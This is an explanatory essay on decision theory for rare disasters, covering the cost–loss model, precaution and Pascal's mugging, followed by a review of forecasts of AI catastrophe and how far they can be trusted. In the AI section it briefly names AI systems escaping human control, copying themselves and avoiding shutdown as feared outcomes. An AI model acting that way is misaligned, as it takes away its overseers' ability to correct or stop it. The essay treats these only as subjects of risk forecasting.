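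The expected-utility answer applies even to a decision taken once. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from conditions on how someone ranks gambles. The person can compare any two gambles, the rankings never run in a circle, and no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. The most contested condition is independence: someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same in both. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had given every outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The argument requires no repetition because the conditions apply to each choice separately.

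In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks uses the same formula for one-off decisions as for independent repeated ones. He illustrates utility with a coin toss. A risk-averse person, who would rather have $1,000 for certain than an even chance of $2,000 or nothing, gives $1,000 more than half the utility of $2,000.

Richardson puts utility into the cost–loss model by giving the best outcome, no expense, a utility of 1 and the worst, the loss L, a utility of 0. Protecting yields U(C), the utility of paying C, for certain. Not protecting yields 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, an average of 1 − p. Protecting is better when:

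**p > 1 − U(C)**

If utility falls in proportion to the money lost, U(C) is 1 − C/L and the threshold is again C/L. Users can find their threshold by asking what probability of the worst outcome would make them indifferent between taking the risk and paying for protection.

A risk-averse user has a higher U(C) and so a lower threshold. Suppose a firm can pay £8,000 to avoid a possible loss of £80,000, and its utility is the logarithm of its remaining assets, so losing half of what it owns is equally bad at any level of wealth. The cost–loss ratio is 0.1 whatever the firm owns, but the threshold depends on the firm's assets.

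| Firm's assets | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| £1,000,000 | 0.096 |
| £100,000 | 0.052 |
| £81,000 | 0.024 |

The rich firm can nearly ignore its risk aversion. The firm that the loss would almost ruin should protect itself at about a quarter of the probability that would justify protection for the rich firm.

Risk aversion does not always favour protection, because protection can fail. Suppose the firm with £100,000 could pay £15,000 for a measure that works only half the time. The measure lowers average expense if the probability of the loss is above 0.375. With logarithmic utility the threshold rises to 0.84, because a firm that pays and still suffers the loss is left with £5,000.

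Some philosophers and economists reject the independence condition. Maurice Allais showed in 1953 that many people violate it by placing extra value on certainty. Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that a rational person may give extra weight to worse outcomes, even when their utility is proportional to money. In her theory, a function r turns the probability of doing better than the worst case into a weight. If r squares the probability, a user with C/L = 0.1 should protect above a probability of about 0.051, nearly the same threshold as for the firm with £100,000. Both theories justify a lower threshold for a single grave decision, but how much lower depends on the user's own attitudes.

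### Waiting for a better forecast

Eisenhower had a third option besides launching the invasion and abandoning it, which was to wait for the next forecast. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, add this option to the cost–loss model. Their example is an organiser with an outdoor event on Saturday who can cancel on Thursday at a cost of C₂, cancel on Friday at a higher cost of C₁, or go ahead and lose L if the weather is bad. On Thursday, the expected cost of waiting is:

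E(wait) = p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L

Here p′ is the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to justify cancelling, and p̂ is the chance of bad weather if Friday's forecast is not that bad. The organiser should cancel on Thursday only if C₂ is less than E(wait). To decide, the organiser has to know both Thursday's forecast of Saturday's weather and how much that forecast may change by Friday.

Suppose L is £100,000, and cancelling costs £20,000 on Thursday and £30,000 on Friday. Thursday's forecast gives a 40% chance of bad weather. The organiser knows from past forecasts that Friday's will give a chance of either 85% or 10%.

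| Friday's forecast | Chance of this forecast | Best action on Friday | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.4 | Cancel | £30,000 |
| 10% | 0.6 | Go ahead | £10,000 |

Waiting costs £18,000 on average, compared with £20,000 for cancelling on Thursday and £40,000 for going ahead regardless. The ordinary rule leads to cancelling on Thursday, since the 40% probability is well above the 20% threshold, but waiting is £2,000 cheaper on average.

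Waiting pays because the new forecast is worth more than the delay costs. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) defines the expected cost of delayed action as the difference between the value of the best action now and the value of the best action later, both judged on the evidence available now. For the organiser this is £10,000, the rise in the cancellation fee. Without a new forecast, the organiser would cancel on Friday for £30,000. The forecast cuts the average cost to £18,000, so it is worth £12,000.

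Small changes reverse the answer. The organiser should cancel on Thursday if cancelling on Friday cost more than £35,000, or if Friday's forecast were less informative and could give only 70% or 20%, because waiting would then cost £24,000. If Friday were too late to cancel, waiting would be the same as going ahead. If the fee did not rise, the organiser would have no reason to cancel early.

Messori, Jewson and Scher (2021), in *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, tested the method on real temperature forecasts and found that it led to better decisions than three simpler rules in most settings. The savings can be modest, though. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, modelled hurricane preparations at Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. Decision makers who planned for better forecasts to arrive saved up to 8% compared with those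 who applied the ordinary rule to each new forecast.

Cities often cannot wait for a more certain forecast before evacuating, because clearing the roads takes two or three days. According to *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, officials who will accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must expect at least 76% of their evacuations to be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. This high ratio follows from the limit they set on misses and the quality of forecasts that far ahead, so it does not show that the officials are overcautious. Faster evacuation would reduce false alarms, as better forecasting does. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* estimates that, in some regions, each six hours cut from evacuation time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

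### Protecting something that can be lost only once

Allan Murphy, Richard Katz and colleagues built a dynamic cost–loss model in 1985 for farmers who face frost night after night. A farmer can lose a crop only once, so each night's decision affects what remains to protect on later nights. Wilks explains that analysts solve such problems backwards from the last night, because the value of saving the crop tonight depends on the farmer's later decisions.

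Quiroga and Cerdá (2009), in *Optimal crop protection against climate risk in a dynamic cost-loss decision-making model*, solved the case in which the farmer has no forecasts and the chance of frost is the same each night. The farmer should leave the crop unprotected early in the season, then protect it every night until the end. This seems odd, since the crop is equally valuable throughout. But a crop saved tonight will still need protecting on the n nights that remain, at a total cost of nC, so the loss that protection prevents tonight is only L − nC. The threshold is therefore:

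**p > C/(L − nC)**

Suppose the crop is worth £100,000, protection costs £2,000 a night and frost has a 3% chance on each of 30 nights. The ordinary threshold is 2%, so the farmer would protect every night, at a total cost of £60,000. Never protecting costs slightly less, £59,900 on average, even though protection is worthwhile on any single night considered alone. The best policy is to take the risk for the first 13 nights and, if the crop survives, protect it for the last 17, which costs £55,600 on average.

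The same reasoning implies that protecting a city over a long period can cost more than it is worth. Few people would accept this, which usually means they put a far higher value on L.

### Keeping options open

Economists' standard account of irreversible choices comes from two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both papers show that a planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too readily, because the averages leave out the value of learning more before choosing.

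Suppose a government can dam a valley now, for a benefit of £20 million, or in ten years, for £17 million. Left wild, the valley will turn out to be worth either nothing or £30 million, with equal probability, and the government will know which in ten years. The wild valley is worth £15 million on average, so comparing averages favours building now. If the government waits, it will build the dam in the bad case and keep the valley in the good one, for an average of £23.5 million. If it expected to learn nothing, waiting would be worth only the £17 million of a late dam. Economists call the £6.5 million difference quasi-option value, and it exceeds the £3 million lost by delay.

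When harm would be permanent, as when a species dies out, protecting early keeps more choices open, but there can be reason to wait if the protection itself is permanent. Jewson and colleagues give the example of a local government that must choose between building a sea defence based on today's projections of sea-level rise and waiting for better ones while the coast remains exposed. A defence that engineers could raise later would make the choice easier, though it would probably cost more to build.

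The benefit in both directions comes from learning. If nobody expects the forecasts to improve, quasi-option value is zero and waiting only delays the decision. People who say a risk is too uncertain to act on are therefore assuming that the uncertainty will shrink while protection is still possible.

### When the loss is almost unlimited

As the potential loss grows without limit, α approaches zero, and any probability above zero justifies protection. Like the raisin grower, the user then protects every time and has no use for a forecast.

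Real budgets are limited, however, and more than one extreme loss is possible. Suppose two hazards would each cause the same enormous loss, and a government can afford to halve the probability of only one. Protecting against the first means giving up protection against the second, so the cost of acting is proportional to the loss. The size of the loss therefore cancels out, and the government should deal with the more probable hazard. The threshold for acting on one hazard is the probability of the other, so a forecast that can show which hazard is more probable becomes valuable again.

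### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a person should live as a believer, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice even if God's existence is improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for a version with finite rewards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a reward. Pascal thinks this very unlikely, so the mugger raises the offer until the expected gain exceeds the contents of the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over. In the cost–loss model, the mugger names L after hearing p, so he can always make L large enough that C/L falls below p. Critics say that arguments for reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe work the same way.

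The simplest defence is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 will die within the next day, a risk such men do not worry about. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), defends a far lower cut-off and puts his own at around 1 in 2 quadrillion.

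The main trouble with a cut-off is that small risks add up. Under Buffon's rule, a person can ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of death each day, but someone who faces that risk every day has about a 42% chance of dying from it within 30 years. Whether a risk falls below the cut-off also depends on how people describe events. A 1% chance of a flood is well above it, but if we divide the same flood into 200 equally likely ranges of depth, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance and counts as negligible. Defenders can apply the cut-off to a whole plan of action and to broad classes of outcome, but they then need a principled way to decide where a plan ends and how broad a class should be.

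A different defence bounds utility. If no loss can exceed some fixed amount, C/L cannot fall below a fixed minimum for a given C, and the mugger's offers stop working. But making a disaster vastly worse then hardly matters once the loss is near the limit. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), adds that such limits can make a choice depend on things it cannot affect, such as how well people's lives went in the distant past. He argues for accepting that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is better than a certain modest one.

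In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to find a comfortable position on small chances of huge gains. Suppose someone with a guaranteed benefit is repeatedly offered the chance to multiply it many times over in exchange for cutting its probability by a tiny proportion, say a thousandth. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 14,000 of them the probability is below one in a million. Someone who accepts every trade gives up a guaranteed benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one, as in Pascal's wager. Someone who stops must at some point refuse an enormous gain because of a trivial fall in probability. The only other option is to have circular preferences.

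Another reply is to accept the arithmetic but dispute the probability. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a claim to control the fate of many people should become less credible roughly in proportion to their number, since few people can ever be in that position. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more general argument in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). Suppose that the true values of possible actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that someone estimates an action's value at X with a standard error of X. Bayes' rule then gives an expected value of X/(1 + X²). This falls as the estimate rises above 1, from 0.5 for an estimate of 1 to about 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and 0.001 for an estimate of 1,000.

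Karnofsky's result depends on the bell curve, which makes very large values almost impossible from the outset. The sizes of earthquakes, epidemics and wars do not follow a bell curve, and a person who assumed they did would dismiss good warnings of the worst cases.

The right answer to the mugger, whatever it is, has little bearing on most decisions about rare disasters. The Japanese advisory for the Nankai Trough was based on a probability of 1 in several hundred and a count of past earthquakes. That probability is far above any cut-off mentioned here and did not depend on how large a loss anyone claimed.

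### Versions of the precautionary principle

All the rules so far require a probability. *Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* describes policy problems in which the likelihood of catastrophe is "unknown or even unknowable", often with irreversible change and long time horizons. Someone who can give a range for the probability can use other rules. The precautionary principle, which entered international environmental law in the late twentieth century, is the best-known attempt to guide decisions without a probability.

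The weak form of the precautionary principle appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Anyone who follows the cost–loss model already meets this standard. The raisin grower, for example, protects the crop at a 3% chance of rain. The weak form rules out one bad argument for doing nothing, but it does not specify when to act.

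The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, sets out a strong form of the precautionary principle. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the causal links are not fully established. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who want to carry out the activity.

Maximin, a more exact rule from decision theory, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the cost–loss model, the worst case is C + (1 − e)L with protection and L without it, so the maximin choice is to protect whenever C is less than eL.

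| Rule | When to protect |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | When p > C/(eL) |
| Weak precautionary principle | Not stated, but uncertainty is no excuse for inaction |
| Strong precautionary principle | When there is a threat of harm, unless the activity's proponents show it is safe |
| Maximin | When C < eL, whatever the value of p |

Maximin can give absurd advice when the probabilities are known. John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull job at home and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job means flying there, and the plane might crash, so maximin requires the dull job. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought maximin reasonable only when the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, cares little for gains above what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner, in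 *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), builds a version of the precautionary principle on Rawls's conditions and adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic. This excludes cases like Pascal's mugger, but deciding which outcomes are realistic requires a rough judgement of probability.

### Can precaution forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution itself, because each might cause harm. Banning nuclear power, for example, removes one risk but may add the risks of burning more coal. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

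This problem arose in practice after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Japan shut down its other reactors and replaced them with imported fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimate that people used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. This is good evidence that precaution can cause deaths, but weaker evidence that the shutdown was a mistake, because nobody can observe the accidents it might have prevented.

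Daniel Steel gives the most developed reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He says that any usable version must specify how serious the harm has to be, how much evidence of it is required, and what precaution follows. He then requires the precaution to be proportional, which has two parts:

- Consistency: the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
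- Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the chooser should prefer the less costly ones.

Climate policy shows how the consistency test works. The philosopher Neil Manson objected that cutting emissions might conceivably cause an economic collapse, which might in turn cause a nuclear war. If a conceivable catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, the precautionary principle forbids both emitting and cutting emissions. Steel answers that such a low standard of evidence can't support any precaution, so the chooser has to require more, such as a scientifically credible mechanism. Under the higher standard, the principle still forbids continued emissions but allows a carbon tax, because there is no credible mechanism by which the tax would cause a catastrophe.

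Steel's test removes the paralysis when the evidence for one danger is clearly better than the evidence for the other. Sunstein's alternative, an "anti-catastrophe principle", also allows maximin when the worst cases are catastrophic and nobody can assign them probabilities, provided the chooser counts the costs and risks of the precaution. Neither proposal settles a case in which the hazard and the precaution could each lead to catastrophe by equally credible routes. The chooser then has to judge which catastrophe is more probable.

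## How accurate forecasts of AI catastrophe are known to be

People who warn of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) usually mean that systems more capable than humans might escape human control, or that people might use such systems to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a deadly virus. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, puts it at effectively zero. Anyone comparing such an estimate with a cost–loss ratio needs to know how much to trust it.

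### Who has estimated the risk, and how

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who distrust all such forecasts, call it the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The 169 participants included specialists in AI and other dangers, and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. They made forecasts, read one another's reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, although they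 could earn money by persuading others.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried that it would. They spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The doubters' median probability of AI catastrophe moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried specialists' from 25% to 20%. The organisers recruited people who disagreed strongly, so these medians don't show the range of informed opinion.

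Surveys reach more people but ask less of them. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports. The commentator Richard Hanania gives quartiles from a survey dated December 2024 in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

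The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists answered once for a world in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant ("slow" progress) and once for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks ("rapid" progress). FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

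| Who answered | Year | Event | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.25–12% |
| Superforecasters, tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | about 0–1% |
| Doubters, after discussion | 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | |
| Worried specialists, after discussion | 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse from AI by 2100 | 20% | |
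| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, no date | 5% | |
| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or extreme loss of power | 10% | 1–25% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% | |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% | |

Some of the spread arises because the forecasts were about different events. A future in which machines rule over a large and healthy human population would count in the surveys but not in the tournament, where extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. But people who answered the same question also disagreed enormously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that seven participants in the tournament, six of them superforecasters, put the chance of extinction from AI at exactly zero, which no evidence could raise under Bayes' rule. Among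 the rest, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%.

In March 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points of that from AI, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

Estimates for smaller disasters are much higher and hard to reconcile. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe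 would be about 85%. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if it did, a one-in-four chance that this would happen by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. Part of the gap arises because the first study counted harm to democracy and privacy. The rest would disappear only if the 18 risks largely described the same catastrophe.

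Agreement between estimates does not always confirm them either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an answer of about 10% from 241 AI language models given the 2023 survey question. It warns that the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. People also read those polls, which may influence their own estimates. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*).

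### The record on questions with known answers

The tournament also included shorter-term questions, so that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could later check participants' accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

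| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models drove all four outcomes, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake instead of four. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. The same people were too optimistic about clean energy, so the mistake did not come from a general doubt about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

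Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The typical individual therefore had no skill relative to these rules, in the sense used for weather forecasts. FRI points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and predicting no change scores well on such questions until an event occurs. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts greatly improved accuracy. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

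Newer panels have made the same mistake about AI. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. (A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them.)

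In April and May 2026 the panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of the year, with length measured as the time a human expert would need. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also shows that, over the previous nine months, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact, the superforecasters by more.

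People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines 421 predictions for the end of 2025 that the website AI Digest collected. The median forecast was almost exactly right on two technical tests and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skill. Respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true figure. The ranges for the technical tests contained it 70–87% of the time, but those for AI companies' revenue were too narrow and contained it only about 58% of the time.

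The forecasters underestimated some of AI's effects and overestimated others. They predicted combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for three leading companies, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

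Forecasters who underestimate the speed of AI progress may still overestimate the harm it will do. The LEAP figures for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 are 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. If these were the only two possibilities and a panel raised its probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, its overall estimate would rise only from 3.6% to 6.8%, because the estimate is just 10% even under rapid progress. Benchmark scores cannot establish whether that 10% is right.

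### Why skill on catastrophe is unknown rather than low

If a forecaster's skill is low but measured, users can correct the stated probabilities using the forecaster's past record. Nobody can do this for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened and most of the forecasts run to 2100. Scripps News's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports a similar objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, that scientific claims have to be open to disproof.

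FRI hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to believe. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This does not show that the long-term forecasts are bad. Participants were fairly similar in accuracy, and 38 questions give only a rough measure of it, so the study would have missed a moderate relationship. Trusting only the most accurate participants gives much the same range of estimates as trusting everybody.

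Participants who were better at predicting what the others would say gave lower probabilities for every catastrophe. But someone can predict a group's opinions without knowing whether those opinions are right.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the forecasts also have no similar past events or established theory to rest on. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles the loss of control over a superhuman machine. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact without having seen one, because they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large a catastrophic one would have to be. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI development and politics. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider the reasons that tournament participants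 gave for their numbers to be the same speculation that anyone might offer.

Even plentiful data can leave a wide range of estimates for the worst cases. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal extends the trend in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and gets a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. A slight downward curve in the trend would cut that probability by a factor of a thousand or more.

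The 2023 discussions help explain why evidence has not settled the dispute. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the doubters' was 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities to some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the worried group and 30% for the doubters. The doubters started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

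The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. FRI will be able to score many more forecasts in 2030, but the participants expect most of their disagreement to remain.

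### Could a track record reveal exaggerated risks?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. They ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

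They consider the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. The argument then runs as follows:

1. F and G differ only on a share ε of events, those with a true probability below 1%.
2. On those events, F's average advantage is of the order of ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score.
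3. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is therefore of the order of ε² or ε³, which is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.
4. Luck gives each score a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores varies by about √(0.1/N).
5. For luck to be much smaller than F's advantage, N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴ with the logarithmic score, or **a hundred million forecasts**, and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score, or **a trillion**.

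Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning is correct for their test, which has forecasters F and G predict different events and compares only their overall scores. A more exact calculation gives about two billion and two trillion forecasts. Nearly all of these are needed to average out luck on ordinary events, where F and G are equally good. If F and G predicted the same events, their scores on the ordinary ones would cancel, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough with either score. Only about 1,000 of those would be for events with a true probability below 1%.

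A still simpler test ignores the ordinary events and looks at what happened after the forecaster said 1%. If the 1% is right and the events are independent, the chance that none of n events happens is:

**(1 − 0.01)ⁿ**

If an event has a 1% chance of happening on each of 300 independent occasions, the probability that it never happens is 0.049. Someone who forecasts 1% on 300 such occasions and never sees the event is therefore almost certainly exaggerating, by the usual standard that chance would produce the result less than one time in twenty. The table gives the number of forecasts needed to apply this test to several estimates of AI risk.

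| Stated probability | Forecasts without a single event that would refute it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.12% | 2,495 |

The number of forecasts that must pass without an event to show that a stated probability is too high is roughly 3 divided by that probability. This test works best on large exaggerations, which would matter most for policy. If the true probability is one in a million, 300 forecasts of 1% will almost certainly pass without an event. G's exaggeration is harder to detect, because the events to which G gives 1% happen 0.5% of the time on average, and telling 0.5% from 1% reliably takes about 3,000 such forecasts. That is still far fewer than a hundred million, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call the systematic overestimation of small risks "simply empirically undetectable".

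Finding 300 events comparable to an AI catastrophe is much harder. The Japan Meteorological Agency could count what followed 1,437 large earthquakes, but there is no such list of times when a new technology might have destroyed humanity. Forecasting websites could supply many 1% forecasts about elections, wars and companies. These would show whether people who say 1% tend to exaggerate in general, but would not settle whether they exaggerate about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with an excellent record on elections would not convince anyone that aliens will land within a year.

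The events must also be independent. When 1,321 researchers answer the same question, there is still only one outcome to check their answers against. The outcomes of different AI questions can also be linked, since one unexpected advance could cause several disasters. Suppose the 300 events came in 30 groups of ten, and the events in each group either all happened or all failed to happen. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would then have a 74% chance of seeing none happen, so 300 forecasts without an event would prove very little.

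Waiting would also do little to show which forecasts are accurate. Suppose someone cannot decide between a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next decade and one who gives 0.1%. If the decade passes safely, the odds shift towards the second forecaster by only about a tenth. A single catastrophe would cast serious doubt on the 0.1% forecast, but if it were human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

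Forecasting records on smaller harms may be more useful. LEAP's forecasts of AI incidents that kill 50 people, and of yearly losses from cybercrime, can be checked in time for people to change their minds. Checking them tests whether forecasters understand how AI causes harm, but applying the results to extinction would again require an assumption about the worst cases.

### How the question changes the answer

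FRI also asked members of the public about extinction, and their answers depended on how it asked the question. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, FRI first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

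A user with a cost–loss ratio of 1 in 1,000 would take protective action based on the first answer but not the second. Titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to numbers they have just seen. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, and mostly see "1 in X" in connection with lotteries or lightning, so the percentage format may raise their answers and the "1 in X" format may lower them. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of hundreds, but the experiment does not show which. It also does not show whether the new format or the added examples mattered more, because FRI introduced both at the same time.

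An FRI employee, commenting personally on the announcement of the tournament's results, expected a smaller effect among the participating experts and superforecasters, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a thousandfold fall, much smaller than the public's, would transform the debate. At the time, nobody had run the experiment on either group.

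Smaller changes in wording can also cause problems. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected its launch report on LEAP after titotal and others showed that it had misdescribed a question about slow and rapid progress. The question asked respondents to predict the judgement of others, according to comments on FRI's *Introducing LEAP*. Even a single set of answers can give different headline numbers. The AI researchers' median was 5%, while their mean was 16.2%.

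### Which way the estimates might be wrong

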